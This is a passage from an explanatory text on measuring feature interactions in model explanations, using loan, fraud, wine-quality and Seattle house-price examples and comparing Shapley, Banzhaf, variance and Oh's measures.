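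The studies used different models and data, but the measures alone can account for a large difference. The loan model shows this if the eight kinds of applicant are equally common:

| Measure | Share due to interactions |
|---|---|
| Variance of the model's outputs | 34% |
| Points in this applicant's built-up list | 80% |
| Oh's measure for this applicant | 92% |

Oh's measure is the highest because it counts a joint effect once for every feature involved. The variance measure is the lowest because an additive model can reproduce part of a joint effect. The second or third figure is more useful for deciding whether single-feature scores are good enough to explain individual predictions, since a model can be almost additive on average and still depend on interactions for a particular applicant.

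### One line for the remainder

A compromise that takes less compute is to report single-feature scores and put the rest of the total on one line. If each feature's effect is measured alone, the loan explanation has four lines: income 20, history 0, collateral 0, and joint effects 80. This takes only d + 2 runs of the model, one for each of the d features plus the baseline and the full input. The lines sum exactly to the total, and the large remainder shows that the single-feature scores leave out most of the explanation.

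What the remainder means depends on which scores are listed above it. Banzhaf values leave a remainder of only 15 points. Shapley values never leave one, so they can't be used for this warning.

Positive and negative interaction terms can also cancel, leaving a remainder of 0. This happens in the four-feature model with one pair in which both features are necessary and another in which either is enough. Comparing each feature's effect alone with its occlusion score detects these interactions, because the two differ by 100 points for all four features. That comparison fails when any two of three features are enough, since both scores are 0 for every feature, but the remainder is then the full 100 points. Both checks are therefore worth doing, and together they take at most 2d + 2 runs.

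The analyst should judge the remainder in points, not only as a percentage of the gap. In the fraud example with two matching foreign countries, the gap is 0 but the remainder is −200 points, so the percentage is undefined.

For a whole set of cases, a variance measure avoids the cancellation. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which studies features extracted from inside neural networks, reports the share of variance that the best sum of single-feature effects leaves unexplained, and how much of that share adding pairs of features explains. An unexplained share of 0.05 means single features explain 95% of the variance. For the loan model, the unexplained share would be 0.34.

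### What readers can make of the list

The loan's built-up list is easy to put into words: "Your income added 20 points. Having both a clean history and collateral added 20, and having all three added another 60." The most likely mistake is to think that losing the income would take away only 20 points, when it would take away 80. Stating next to the list how many points would be lost without each factor would prevent this. The taken-down list, with its three negative lines, would probably confuse most applicants.

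Longer lists of terms need grouping. Cheon and colleagues' model of house prices near Seattle has 21 inputs, including latitude, longitude and postal code. They added up all the single and pair terms for these three and showed the total as one location effect, which ranged from about −$248,000 to +$522,000 for all but the most extreme houses. To explain an interaction between size and location, they reported that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet added $300,000 in the north of the area but $268,000 in the south. Such comparisons are much easier to understand than a pair term.

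Features can interact in different ways and still get the same interaction score. Oh gives two cases that both score −0.25. In one, either feature is enough by itself. In the other, the model needs both features and one is missing, so the one that is present has no effect. Oh therefore proposes labels such as "amplified", "redundant" or "gated" (switched off by another feature). Among pairs of nearly identical SHAP scores, 45–57% had different labels, depending on the data set. For example, alcohol scored 0.170 and 0.175 in two wine-quality predictions, but it acted by itself in the first and was amplified by other features in the second.

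The labels depend on the threshold below which the analyst ignores an effect. On models with known logic, they were correct about 95% of the time with Oh's usual threshold, but only 60–70% of the time with a threshold a tenth as large. Accuracy tests also can't measure how useful readers find the labels. Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge that adding interactions may make explanations harder to understand, and they call for studies of how people read them.
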